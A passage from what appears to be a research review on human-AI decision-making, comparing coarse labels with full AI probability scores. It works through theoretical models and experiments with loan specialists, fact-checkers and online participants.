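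Withholding all scores between 40% and 60% reduces it to just over 340. A judge who sees no score can infer that it was near 50%, feels no pressure to decide either way, and relies on private information. Scores that close to 50% were of little use anyway.

The benefit depends on fear that starts abruptly at 50%. If the fear of a wrong release instead grows steadily as the score rises, and the fear of a needless detention grows at the same rate as the score falls, the two fears nearly cancel around 50%. In the example, withholding a band of scores centred on 50% then makes decisions worse however large the penalties are, because the missing score moves the judge further from the best decision than the fear does. A designer would therefore need to know how the fear varies with the score, which is harder to find out than whether the fear exists.

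McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that the judge and the designer agree on how bad the two errors are. If they disagree, over-adherence can be useful to the designer because it pulls the judge towards the designer's preferred action. In their model, it is better to leave out any explicit recommendation when the judge already sees the score, because the recommendation can only distort the decision.

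### Misread scores

Dreyfuss and Hoong consider people who want the right outcome but misjudge the evidence. They define a disagreement region as the set of cases in which such a person acts differently from a perfect reasoner with the same information. They propose calibrated coarsening, which means choosing the categories so that these regions shrink.

Suppose a loan officer should deny a loan when default is more likely than not. For one application, the algorithm could give a low, middle or high score. Correctly combined with the file, these scores would imply a default risk of 10%, 40% or 80%, respectively. The officer gives the score too little weight and instead estimates 30%, 55% or 70%. The officer therefore correctly approves the loan after the low score and denies it after the high score, but wrongly denies it after the middle score.

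Now suppose the system merges the lowest and middle scores into "low risk". If the two scores are equally common, an officer who sees that label will estimate the risk at 42.5%, halfway between 30% and 55%, and will approve in both cases. Approving is the right decision, even though the officer still overestimates the merged group's risk, which is 25%.

Merging the lowest and middle scores into one "low risk" label can also backfire. If the middle score is nine times as common as the lowest, the officer's belief after seeing "low risk" will be 52.5%, and the officer will deny all of these loans, including those they would have approved after seeing the lowest score. On a continuous scale, the designer can respond by moving the cutoff so that "low risk" covers fewer doubtful cases and is more persuasive.

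Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the person's private information in each case, the best output is always a yes-or-no label that splits the scores into two groups. This label is strictly better than the score whenever the person's beliefs deviate from correct reasoning. The person is choosing between two actions, so they need to learn only which one is right, and they could misread any further detail. With the right split, people who give the algorithm too much weight make exactly the decisions a perfect reasoner would. People who give it too little weight do so only if their under-response is mild. Otherwise, the label removes some of their errors.

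The proof needs two assumptions about the person. Higher scores must push their beliefs in the right direction, and their belief after seeing a label must be some weighted average of the beliefs they would have had after seeing the scores it covers. The weights can be wrong. The second assumption would fail if the words "high risk" made an officer panic and become surer of default than any score in that category would have made them.

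A bank can't adjust the cutoff for each applicant to suit what the loan officer is thinking, so it needs a single cutoff for all cases. Dreyfuss and Hoong's approximate rule is to set it at the risk where the algorithm, deciding alone, would switch from one action to the other, which they call the AI-only boundary. If both errors are equally bad, this boundary is a risk of 50%.

Moving the cutoff changes what the label recommends for cases near it. It also changes who follows the label, because how convincing a label is depends on the range of scores it covers. The approximate rule works if small shifts in the cutoff hardly affect who follows the label, and if the cases where people follow it are typical of all cases. Dreyfuss and Hoong think both conditions are common, since few people would react differently to a cutoff of 52% than to one of 50%.

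This is consistent with McLaughlin and Spiess's result that advice generally needs a different cutoff from automation, although the two seem to conflict. The sharp example shows why. With costs of nine to one, the algorithm alone should switch at M = 0.1, where 10% of cases end badly. If the label uses the same cutoff, a person whose own number H is above 0.91 will ignore "low risk" and take the cautious action. Among the cases at M = 0.1 in which the person follows the label, only about 1% end badly. These cases are far from typical, so the approximate rule fails, and the designer should apply "low risk" to many more cases.

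The rule only picks the best cutoff for a two-way label. It doesn't show that the label leads to better decisions than the full score when the designer doesn't know the person's private information. A single cutoff will correct some people's errors and lead others to make new ones, and Dreyfuss and Hoong treat the net effect as an empirical question.

### Accuracy at each score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) defines V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated probability of x. Bias, private information and effort all affect V(x), but the designer doesn't need to separate their effects or model how people think.

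If a system pools several scores, the person learns only their average. Pooling therefore lowers accuracy if the average accuracy across the separate scores is higher than the accuracy at the average score. This is true for any set of scores if V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the curve.

Suppose a person checks every case with a method that is right 75% of the time and independent of the algorithm, then follows whichever is more reliable, the check or the score. The person is right 75% of the time when the score is 60%, and 90% of the time when it is 90%. If the two scores are equally common, average accuracy is 82.5%. Pooling them would show the person 75% every time and reduce accuracy to 75%. V is convex here, so the full score is better.

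The effort of checking can reverse this. Suppose a thorough check is right 90% of the time, but the person thinks it is worth the trouble only if it raises accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. At a score of 60%, checking adds 30 points, so the person checks and is right 90% of the time. At 80%, checking would add only 10 points, so the person follows the score and is right 80% of the time. If the two scores are equally common, the average is 85%. If the system pools them and shows 70% for every case, checking adds 20 points, so the person checks every case and is right 90% of the time.

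| Scores shown | Person whose check is free, right 75% of the time | Person whose check takes effort, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 60% and 90%: average accuracy 82.5% | 60% and 80%: average accuracy 85% |
| Pooled | 75%: accuracy 75% | 70%: accuracy 90% |

The second person has to do extra work to be more accurate. If the effort of each check counts as a loss of 15 points, separate scores give 85 − 7.5 = 77.5 points and pooling gives 90 − 15 = 75. A hospital that pooled scores to keep its doctors alert would get better diagnoses by using more of their time, which it might prefer to use elsewhere.

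The drop in effort has to be large to make V non-convex. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with less precise assessments. In their own fact-checking experiment, people also worked less when the AI was confident, but the estimated V was still convex.

In this framework, under-response alone doesn't justify coarsening. A person who is right 80% of the time when shown a score of 90% would do better to follow the score. But V can still be convex, and then the remedy is to automate the confident cases and show full scores for the rest. Pooling extreme scores helps only if under-response worsens so much towards the extremes that V becomes concave there.

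Much of this apparent conflict with Dreyfuss and Hoong's theorem comes from what the designer knows. If every case came with the same private information, the loan officer's mistake would put a dip in V at the scores the officer misreads, so V would not be convex and pooling would help under either theory. When private information varies from case to case, the dips fall at different scores and can average out into a convex curve.

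### When the person and the algorithm share information

The V(x) approach relies on the strong assumption that a message affects accuracy only through the probability it implies. If the average risk behind the words "high risk" is 75%, they must have the same effect as "75%". A message that stands for an even mix of 50% and 90% must also have the same effect as "70%". The assumption allows for changing effort and many kinds of biased updating, as long as the person's information is otherwise independent of the algorithm's.

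It usually fails when the person's information overlaps with the algorithm's. Agarwal and colleagues give an extreme case in which the person and the algorithm always know the same thing. If a message reveals that the score is 50%, the person knows nothing more and is right half the time. If the message means "either 0% or 100%, equally likely", the average is still 50%, but the person knows which of the two it is and is always right.

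Dreyfuss and Hoong allow any degree of overlap between the person's information and the algorithm's. In their loan experiment the overlap was complete, because the officers' reading of an application did not help predict repayment once the algorithm's score was known. Automation would beat every form of advice in such a setting, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, so a label is useful only if the law or the institution requires a human decision. The people in the fact-checking experiment did add information of their own.

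Overlap also creates a bias called correlation neglect, in which people treat two pieces of evidence as independent although both rest on the same facts. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model it with a pool of equally informative cues. The person averages some of the cues and the algorithm averages others. The overlap λ is the share of the algorithm's cues that the person already has. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures how informative each source is: τ_0 for general background knowledge, τ_H for the person's cues and τ_A for the algorithm's. If the person's task is to estimate a quantity and loss is the squared error, then

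loss alone = 1 / (τ_0 + τ_H)

loss with the algorithm = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The term 1/T is the loss the person would have if the sources really were independent. The other term is the price of overlap.

Suppose a doctor has eight cues and background knowledge worth another eight, so that τ_0 and τ_H are both 1. The algorithm uses four cues, three of which the doctor already has, so τ_A is 0.5 and λ is 0.75. The doctor's loss is 0.50 without the algorithm and would be 0.489 with perfect use of its estimate. A doctor who mistakes the estimate for independent confirmation has a loss of 0.52, which is worse than not seeing it. If the doctor already had only one of the four cues, the loss would fall to 0.44 even with the same mistake.

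Amin and colleagues show that in this model an algorithm always helps if λ is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if it is strong enough that τ_A exceeds (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1). They compare showing the estimate with withholding it and don't consider labels, but their result undermines any general assumption that more information is safer.

Correlation neglect can look like too much trust in the algorithm or too little. The doctor in the example gives the algorithm's estimate a weight of 20%, but the right weight is about 9% because most of the estimate repeats what the doctor already knew. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's setting, the algorithm has all the loan officer's information, so the correct weight on the officer's own reading is zero. An officer who treats that reading as new evidence relies too little on the algorithm. A designer who sees only that people rely too much or too little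 on an algorithm can't tell whether the cause is their attitude to machines or their neglect of shared evidence.

Shared evidence is probably common. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* reports that current language models' errors on real forecasting tasks are often positively correlated with people's errors. Changing the prompts reduced the correlation in some cases, but not reliably.

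### An adviser with other aims

In the examples so far, the designer and the decision-maker have wanted the same outcome, except that the judge also wanted to avoid blame. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, study what happens when their goals differ, for example when a loan manager favours certain applicants but the bank wants profit.

A designer can steer a naive manager by misreporting. If the manager treats a 20% default risk as 33%, the algorithm can report the 20% risk as 6%, and the manager will act as if it were 20%. But a manager who knows the designer's aims and consciously wants different decisions will correct for the misreporting. If the two sides keep adjusting to each other, the exaggeration grows until the reports contain almost no information.

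When the algorithm's advice and the decision-maker's response each take account of the other, the algorithm can send only coarse messages. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, these messages reveal only which interval the case falls in. Xu and Dean adapt this result from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed advice from an interested party.

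Suppose a defendant's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the judge chooses a level of supervision on the same scale. The designer wants supervision to equal the risk, while the judge wants it 0.1 higher. The judge couldn't trust exact scores, because the designer would gain by understating them. Suppose the algorithm instead labels defendants "low" if their risk is below 0.7 and "high" if it is above. Defendants labeled "low" have an average risk of 0.35, so the judge chooses 0.45. Those labeled "high" have an average risk of 0.85, so the judge chooses 0.95. For a defendant at exactly 0.7, both choices are 0.25 away from what the designer wants. Below 0.7 the designer prefers the result of the "low" label, and above 0.7 the result of the "high" label, so the designer has no reason to mislabel anyone.

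The number of usable categories depends on how far the judge's preferred level of supervision is from the designer's. In this example, a third category is possible only if the judge's preferred level exceeds the designer's by less than about 0.083. If the gap is 0.25 or more, no message is credible and the judge ignores the algorithm.

Unlike the other theories, this one gives no reason to prefer a label. Both sides in the example would do better with truthful scores. The judge would always get the preferred level of supervision, and the designer's average squared miss would be 0.010 instead of 0.041. Coarse messages work better only because the designer can't credibly promise to tell the truth. McLaughlin and Spiess, like Dreyfuss and Hoong, avoid this problem by assuming that the designer publicly commits to a fixed rule. That assumption is reasonable for a scoring tool with a published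 formula, but less so for software whose owner can quietly retune it after seeing how users respond. Xu and Dean also assume that the judge has no private information about the case, which removes one of the main reasons for having a judge.

### What would count against each theory

The fear theory predicts that people will follow the same advice less closely when nobody will review their mistakes. An experimenter could test this by varying whether mistakes are reviewed. A less clean test would be to show everyone the score and give half of them a recommendation calculated from that score alone. The recommendation adds no information, so any extra adherence must have another cause. Finding no extra adherence would be less conclusive, because the bare score may already work as a recommendation.

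If Dreyfuss and Hoong are right about why labels help, the gains should come from cases in the disagreement region. People who already combine the evidence correctly should gain nothing from a label, and a label with a cutoff near the AI-only boundary should help more than one with a cutoff far from it. If labels helped equally wherever the designer put the cutoff, that would suggest they help simply because people find two categories easier to use.

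Agarwal and colleagues' theory is the easiest to falsify because, once an experimenter has measured V(x) by showing people full scores, it predicts the accuracy of every coarser display. A message described as an even mix of 50% and 90% should produce the same accuracy as a plain 70%, and the words "high risk" should produce the same accuracy as the average probability they stand for. A clear difference in either comparison would mean that V(x) is not enough to choose a display.

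If people show correlation neglect, a weak algorithm should start to do harm as the experimenter gives them more of the cues it uses, and telling them which cues are shared should reduce that harm. Xu and Dean's model predicts that a judge who knows the designer has different goals will stop responding to small differences between scores, unless the designer has to report the scores truthfully.

The theories differ most when people follow scores too little. Fear of overruling advice makes people follow it too closely, so fear can't be the main reason that a label does better in this case. A label can still help these people under Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory, but under Agarwal and colleagues' theory it can do so only if V bends downwards somewhere among the scores that the label pools.

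## Two experiments that showed the same AI as a score or as categories

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their theory on loan specialists, who decided more accurately with a yes-or-no label than with the probability behind it. Agarwal and colleagues tested theirs on fact-checkers drawn from the public, who did about equally well with an exact probability and with one of three categories. Both groups turned out to follow AI predictions too little. The experiments differ in much more than the number of categories, and some of the difference in their results may be due to chance.

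### Loan specialists with a yes-or-no label

In October and early November 2024, Dreyfuss and Hoong had 149 people in the United States review loan applications. All had worked for at least a year as loan officers, underwriters or processors, and they averaged 12 years of experience. About two-thirds came through LinkedIn and Indeed, a quarter through the survey platform Prolific, and the rest through the freelancing site Upwork. The applications were real ones submitted to Home Credit, a multinational lender whose records show which borrowers repaid on time.

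The specialists saw the loan amount, the yearly payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in their current job. The instructions told them that the AI model also had access to all of this. The model's output was the probability of repayment, so a high score meant a low risk.

After ten practice decisions without AI, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw no AI output, and in another they saw the repayment probability. In the other three, they saw a label that began with "Yes" or "No" and stated whether the applicant's AI score was above a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70. A "More details" tab explained the cutoff and how accurate the label was.

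Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision, either approving a loan that the borrower repaid or denying one that the borrower didn't repay. The right decision threshold was therefore 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong preregistered the prediction that the label with this cutoff would do best.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions | Difference from label cut at 50, in points (standard error) | Same difference, adjusted for the application (standard error) |
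|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.8% | −6.0 (1.7) | −5.7 (1.4) |
| Repayment probability | 69.8% | −4.0 (1.7) | −2.9 (1.4) |
| Label cut at 30 | 68.8% | −5.0 (1.7) | −4.0 (1.4) |
| Label cut at 50 | 73.8% | – | – |
| Label cut at 70 | 66.6% | −7.2 (1.7) | −5.8 (1.4) |

Specialists without the AI were right only slightly more often than the 66% they would have scored by approving every application. They would have been right 82% of the time if they had approved only the applications the AI scored above 50. Seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by only 2 points over having no AI, which was not statistically significant. Seeing a label that divided the scores at 50 raised accuracy about a third of the way from its level with the probability to 82%.

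The right-hand column compares the formats on the same application. This reduces the label's lead over the probability from 4.0 points to 2.9, because the label had by chance appeared with somewhat easier applications. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 5.6 points.

Even that interval may be too narrow. The unadjusted standard errors match those from treating all 7,450 decisions as independent, although each person made 50 of them. The regression results also imply that everyone judged the same 50 or so applications, with the format for each application chosen at random. The 66% and 82% benchmarks would then be 33 and 41 applications out of 50. If the AI happened to be unusually accurate on this small set of borrowers, any format that made people follow it more would look better than it would on other borrowers.

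The label cut at 50 beat the probability in all five positions in the running order, so practice and tiredness don't explain its lead. The result is weaker among the 96 people who came through LinkedIn and Indeed, where the label led by 4.0 points (standard error 2.1), or 1.8 points after adjustment (standard error 1.8). A larger sample would have helped. Hoong and Dreyfuss planned for 300 participants, about twice as many as took part, when they registered the experiment (*Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, 2024).

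### Where the label helped

Most of the gain came from applications with middling scores. When the AI's score was between 34 and 66, specialists were right 66% of the time when they saw the label with a cutoff of 50 and 58% when they saw the probability. The gain was about 3 percentage points for both lower and higher scores. In the middle range, the label reduced the share of decisions that wrongly denied a loan from 26% to 15%, while the share that wrongly approved one rose from 17% to 18%.

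The theory of calibrated coarsening predicts this pattern, because "Yes" is stronger evidence of repayment than a score of 55%. Estimates for the group as a whole suggest that people typically followed the label if, before seeing it, they had put the chance of repayment between about 40% and 90%. Outside that range, they tended to overrule it.

The specialists also stated how likely they thought each applicant was to repay. Most approved when their own final estimate was above 50% and denied when it was below. Their mistakes therefore came mainly from wrong estimates, and rarely from decisions that didn't match their estimates.

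A separate puzzle gives some further support. Participants estimated the chance that a bicycle was defective after a human inspector had flagged it, and again after an equally accurate AI had. Someone who gives a lower answer for the AI is discounting evidence because it came from a machine. The 36 specialists who gave the AI the most weight relative to the human did 2.7 points better with the repayment probability than with the label (standard error 3.0). The other 113 did 4.4 points better with the label (standard error 1.7). This fits the idea that a label should help most where people under-respond, although the groups are small and the study compared many other groups, including men with women and younger with older specialists.

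Decisions made with the labels cut at 30 and 70 were about as good as decisions made without AI, so having only two categories to think about was not enough to improve them. But a perfect reasoner would also have done worse with those cutoffs. "Above 30" covers an applicant at 40%, whom the specialist should deny, as well as one at 90%. These results confirm that the cutoff has to be near the decision threshold in this setting, but they are weaker evidence about why the label cut at 50 beat the probability.

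### What the specialists chose and paid for

Specialists averaged 42.6 seconds per application when shown the label with a cutoff of 50, about 3 seconds (7%) less than when shown the probability (p = 0.042). An underwriter who handles a hundred applications a day would save about five minutes.

At the end, participants chose what help they wanted for two more decisions. Sixty-nine chose the probability, 45 chose a label with a cutoff they could set themselves, and 35 chose no AI, so more than half turned down the most detailed output. People who had done best without AI mostly chose no AI. But of those who had done best with one of the labels, only 31% chose a label and 50% chose the probability. Ten decisions per format are too few to show reliably which one suits a person, so some people who didn't choose the format they had done best with may still have chosen well.

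The amounts people would pay were just as mixed. On average, those who had chosen a label would give up 3.8 cents of the 10-cent bonus to have it, while those who had chosen the probability would give up 2.5 cents for it but 3.1 cents for a label. Answers varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of about 4 cents.

People who chose a label tended to set its cutoff above 50, which means they wanted stronger evidence of repayment before the AI labeled an applicant "Yes". Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this reflects lenders training their staff to look for clearly good applicants. The bonus scheme gave participants no reason to be that strict.

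They also estimated what would happen if each specialist got the cutoff that suited them best. Their statistical model used each specialist's past decisions to predict how they would respond to each label, then simulated decisions on 1,000 new applications. It kept 55% of the specialists on the cutoff of 50, moved 30% to 70 and moved 15% to 30. The predicted gain over giving everyone the cutoff of 50 was 2.5 points, nearly as large as the label's adjusted lead over the probability.

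This gain is a forecast from the same model that assigned the cutoffs. Choosing the best of three uncertain predictions for each person tends to exaggerate the benefit, although the model limits this by pulling individual estimates towards those of similar people. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a second experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, that would test personal cutoffs directly. Its first stage records how each loan officer decides, and its second stage gives them signals based on that record. The 2025 paper on the first experiment includes instructions for a three-category version with cutoffs at 50 and 70, and mentions plans to give people information that the AI lacks, such as interviews with applicants. It contains no results from any of this work.

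### Fact-checkers with exact probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues chose a task that people can do without training. In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements were true or false. The statements came from a database of claims based on Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. Participants could search the web, and an on-screen link opened a Google search on the topic. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probability estimates raised their chance of also winning $20.

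The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the best models available, working without web access. For each statement, the researchers compared how likely the model was to answer "true" or "false". They converted the result into a calibrated probability by checking how often statements with similar results were true. In this first stage, participants always saw the exact probability.

These answers gave an estimate of V(x), people's accuracy after seeing a probability of x:

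| Probability shown | People who see it are right | Following the AI would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People improved a lot on the AI's accuracy when its prediction was uncertain. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow its prediction. These gains and losses almost cancelled out, so people who saw the AI's probabilities were right 73.5% of the time overall, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone.

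Later analysis attributed most of the under-response to overconfidence. The researchers estimated that accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if people had weighted their own evidence correctly, but by only 0.1 points if they had weighted the AI's evidence correctly. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave 50%.

Even so, the estimated curve was close to convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity (p = 0.96). Showing the exact probability should then work best whenever a person makes the decision.

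The curve also implied that three categories would be almost as good as the exact probability. It is close to three joined straight lines, and along a straight line the average accuracy at several scores equals the accuracy at their average, so merging the scores within each line loses very little accuracy. The best cutoffs between categories were 40% and 68%. Predicted accuracy was 67.3% with no AI information, 73.2% with three categories and 73.5% with the exact probability, so three categories would keep about 95% of the gain.

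Agarwal and colleagues plot a prediction for two categories but don't print the number. The averages they print for the three categories imply that merging any two neighbouring categories would give an accuracy of about 71%. The best two-way split should do at least that well, keeping at least roughly two-thirds of the gain.

### Testing the predictions on new people

In September 2024, each of 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. In two of these, the AI decided the cases it was sure about, and people decided the rest.

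| What people saw | Who decided | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share of true statements | People | 67.3% | 68.9% (0.4) |
| One of three average probabilities | People | 73.2% | 72.5% (0.4) |
| Exact probability | People | 73.5% | 72.3% (0.4) |
| Only the average probability of the cases left to them | AI when sure, otherwise people | 74.8% | 74.7% (0.1) |
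| Exact probability | AI when sure, otherwise people | 75.1% | 74.9% (0.2) |

People did 0.2 points better with three categories than with the exact probability (standard error 0.5). The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference much bigger than 1 point in either direction. People also spent practically the same time on each statement in both conditions.

The three categories were a demanding test of the theory's assumption that only the probability in a message matters, and the results supported it. When participants saw a probability of 24%, which was an average over many different scores, the theory predicted that they would be right 73% of the time, and they were. When they saw 81%, the theory predicted 79%, and they were right 78% of the time.

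The assumption was less accurate when people had no AI information. They were right 68.9% of the time instead of the predicted 67.3%, probably because statements the AI is sure about are also easier for people. A mixture of easy and hard statements is therefore easier on average than statements the AI scores at 65%. As a result, the measured benefit of showing people the exact probability was about 3.5 points, not 6.2.

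Letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut the average human time per statement by more than half. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining cases added only a further 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers consider what a stronger AI would change. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, judged 86.4% of statements correctly when it could search the web. Its real accuracy was probably higher, because the researchers checked 20 cases in which it disagreed with the database and found the database's answer wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

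If people responded to this model's probabilities as the 2024 participants had responded to GPT-4o's, they would be right 83.0% of the time, 3.4 percentage points below the AI alone. Under the best division of labour, 13.9% of the statements would still go to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but accuracy would be only about 0.4 points higher than with the AI alone.

This update used no new participants and assumes that V(x) stays the same. If it does, the exact probability remains the best display, however good the AI becomes. That is less certain than it was in 2024, because an AI that can search the web will find much of what people find, and the theory becomes unreliable when people and the AI share information. A better model therefore makes fact-checking more like the loan specialists' situation.

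### Why the results differ

Chance could account for part of the disagreement. The label's adjusted lead over the probability was 2.9 points in the loan study, and three categories led the exact probability by 0.2 points in the fact-checking study. These leads differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.5, which is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The fact-checking result is also less certain than it looks. In the first arrangement each person saw, accuracy was 74.3% with three categories and 72.1% with the exact probability. This 2.2-point gap has a standard error of about 1.2 and uses only a fifth of the data, but it is in the same direction as the loan result.

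If the two results really conflict, the best explanation is that the fact-checkers had useful information the AI lacked and the loan specialists didn't. The loan specialists' reading of an application added nothing to the AI's score, so they lowered their chance of being right whenever they went against it, and any format that made them follow it more was bound to help. The fact-checkers could look things up, and their unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's. Some of their disagreements with the AI were therefore well founded, and a display that suppressed those would have made some decisions worse.

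Agarwal and colleagues provide evidence for this explanation from their own participants. They calculated that the best display for simply making people agree with the AI would be a two-way signal with a cutoff at about 52%, much like the label that worked for the loan specialists. The same behaviour can therefore make either a label or an exact probability the better display, depending on whether people should follow the AI.

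Agreement is only a rough measure of accuracy, even when people have nothing to add to the AI's advice. Going against a score of 55% lowers the chance of being right from 55% to 45%, while going against one of 95% lowers it from 95% to 5%. The calculation counts both disagreements equally, so it gives too much weight to middling scores, where a label increases agreement most.

A bank that could automate the loan decisions would have got 82% of them right, 8 points more than the specialists did with their best format. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026), which applies a theory of biased updating to AI-assisted lending, finds that redesigning the information is least able to correct people's mistakes in the decisions where information is most valuable. In the fact-checking test, too, people who made every decision themselves did no better with any display than the AI alone,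 which was right 73.3% of the time. But in that test it was worth having people decide the cases the AI was unsure about.

The number of categories also matters. The loan label helped most with middling scores because it put every application on one side of 50. A three-way display leaves many of these cases in the middle category, where fact-checkers saw "57%", which gives little reason to choose either answer. Nobody in the test stage received a two-way label, so the experiment did not test the feature that seems to have helped the loan specialists. Its prediction that two categories would do worse than three depends on V(x) and has not been tested in the same way.

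The two experiments also worded the advice differently. The fact-checkers always saw a number, never words such as "likely true", even when the system had merged several scores, because Agarwal and colleagues wanted to avoid any effect of language. The loan specialists saw "Yes" or "No" followed by the cutoff, and had to work out what probability that implied. "Yes" may also have sounded like advice to approve. The loan study therefore changed the amount of detail and the wording at the same time, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed.

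Professional experience is the most obvious difference between the participants, but there is little evidence that it matters. If experience made labels more useful, the most experienced loan specialists should have gained the most from them. But the label's adjusted advantage over the probability was 2.1 points among specialists with more years in the job and 4.0 among those with fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

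Professionals and the public may still under-respond to AI advice for different reasons. Agarwal and colleagues note that radiologists in earlier research gave the AI too little weight but judged their own evidence about right, whereas the fact-checkers mainly overrated their own evidence. They suggest that professionals know their abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overestimate themselves. However, the two groups also did different tasks.

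A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would compare the exact score with a two-way output in the same participants, wording the two-way output as "above 50" for some and as the average probability of the category for others. Half of the cases would come with useful information that the AI lacked. If private information is the main reason for the disagreement, the two-way output should help only in the cases without such information, whichever wording people see. If the advantage comes from the "Yes" itself, it should disappear when the message gives an average probability instead.

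## Experiments that add confidence, change the wording or withhold advice

The loan experiment changed both the amount of detail and the wording, but other researchers have tested designs between a bare label and a bare score. Some add a confidence figure to a label, some describe a risk without recommending an action, and some give no advice in certain cases. Few of these experiments include both a plain label and a plain score, but they show how much people's use of advice depends on things other than the number of categories.

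### Adding confidence to a label

A label with a confidence figure can carry as much information as a risk score. If the cutoff is 50%, "high risk, 80% confident" means the same as a score of 80%, and "low risk, 80% confident" means the same as a score of 20%.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 people from eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants guessed first, then chose between their own guess and the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

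Participants who saw the confidence figure chose the AI's answer more often (p = 0.035), mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it chose the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. The figure therefore helped people adjust their trust to the case, but it did not significantly change their final accuracy.

The task left little room for confidence scores to improve accuracy. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI was also more accurate than participants at every level of its confidence, so they could have done well by always accepting its answer, which requires only a label. When the AI was confident, participants rarely disagreed with it, so extra trust changed few answers. When it was unsure, their own guesses were no better. The comparison between a label and a label with confidence also rests on only 36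 people, because half of the participants had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its answer.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two problems that could be confused in this result: following the AI too often or too rarely, and failing to tell its good advice from its bad advice. Suppose a person and an AI disagree about ten yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI has a 90% chance of being right in five cases and a 30% chance in the other five. A person who follows it only in the first five will be right about eight times on average. A person who follows it equally often, but in five cases picked at random, will average only five. Showing the AI's confidence in each case can help people choose when to follow it, but only if they are the better judge in some cases, which the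 census participants mostly weren't.

Telling people how accurate an AI is overall seems to do less than giving its confidence in each case. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw the label "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. The label depended on whether an AI put that probability above or below 50%. About half of the participants also read the AI's overall accuracy, which was 76%, and how often it correctly labelled people in each age group.

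Reading that the AI was 76% accurate barely changed how people responded to its label. Afterwards, those who had read the figure estimated the AI's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those who had not. Across both groups, people left 79% of their answers unchanged. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, far below the AI's 76.3%.

People moved most when the label contradicted something they were nearly sure of. Participants who put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less averaged 2.5% before an "Over 21" label and 32% after it. Those who started between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 points. Bayes' rule, applied to the AI's actual hit rates, would move someone from 2.5% to about 7%, and someone from 45% to about 69%. This benchmark assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's and that the starting beliefs are well calibrated. People who are often wrong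 when they feel nearly certain have good reason to move further than the benchmark implies.

A simple rule predicted these answers better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. Under this simple rule, people ignore a label that agrees with them and otherwise move part of the way to 50%. People who follow it learn from the label only which side of 50% the answer is on and have to guess how strong the evidence is. A score would provide that information, but Kovach and colleagues didn't test one.

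### When a calibrated percentage misleads

Even a calibrated score can point people the wrong way if they have private information, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove. An invented example shows how. An algorithm gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a disease and another 100 a 60% risk, and both scores are calibrated. The doctor's own impression divides the patients further:

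| Doctor's impression | Score of 40% | Score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50 patients, 50% ill | 80 patients, 70% ill |
| Not worried | 50 patients, 30% ill | 20 patients, 20% ill |

The bottom row could arise if a high score in a patient who looks well often reflects a harmless condition that the doctor recognises and the algorithm doesn't. A doctor with a decision threshold of 25% should test everyone except the 20 patients in the bottom right-hand corner. That means testing a patient who looks well and has a score of 40%, but sending home one who looks just as well and has a score of 60%. Few doctors would discover this rule, because a higher score seems like a reason for more caution.

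Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person never becomes less cautious as the score rises. A doctor who follows this rule does best here by testing everyone, just as they would if both scores were replaced by the same "high risk" label, so the score's extra detail doesn't help. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because a doctor who knew the whole table could use the score to do better.

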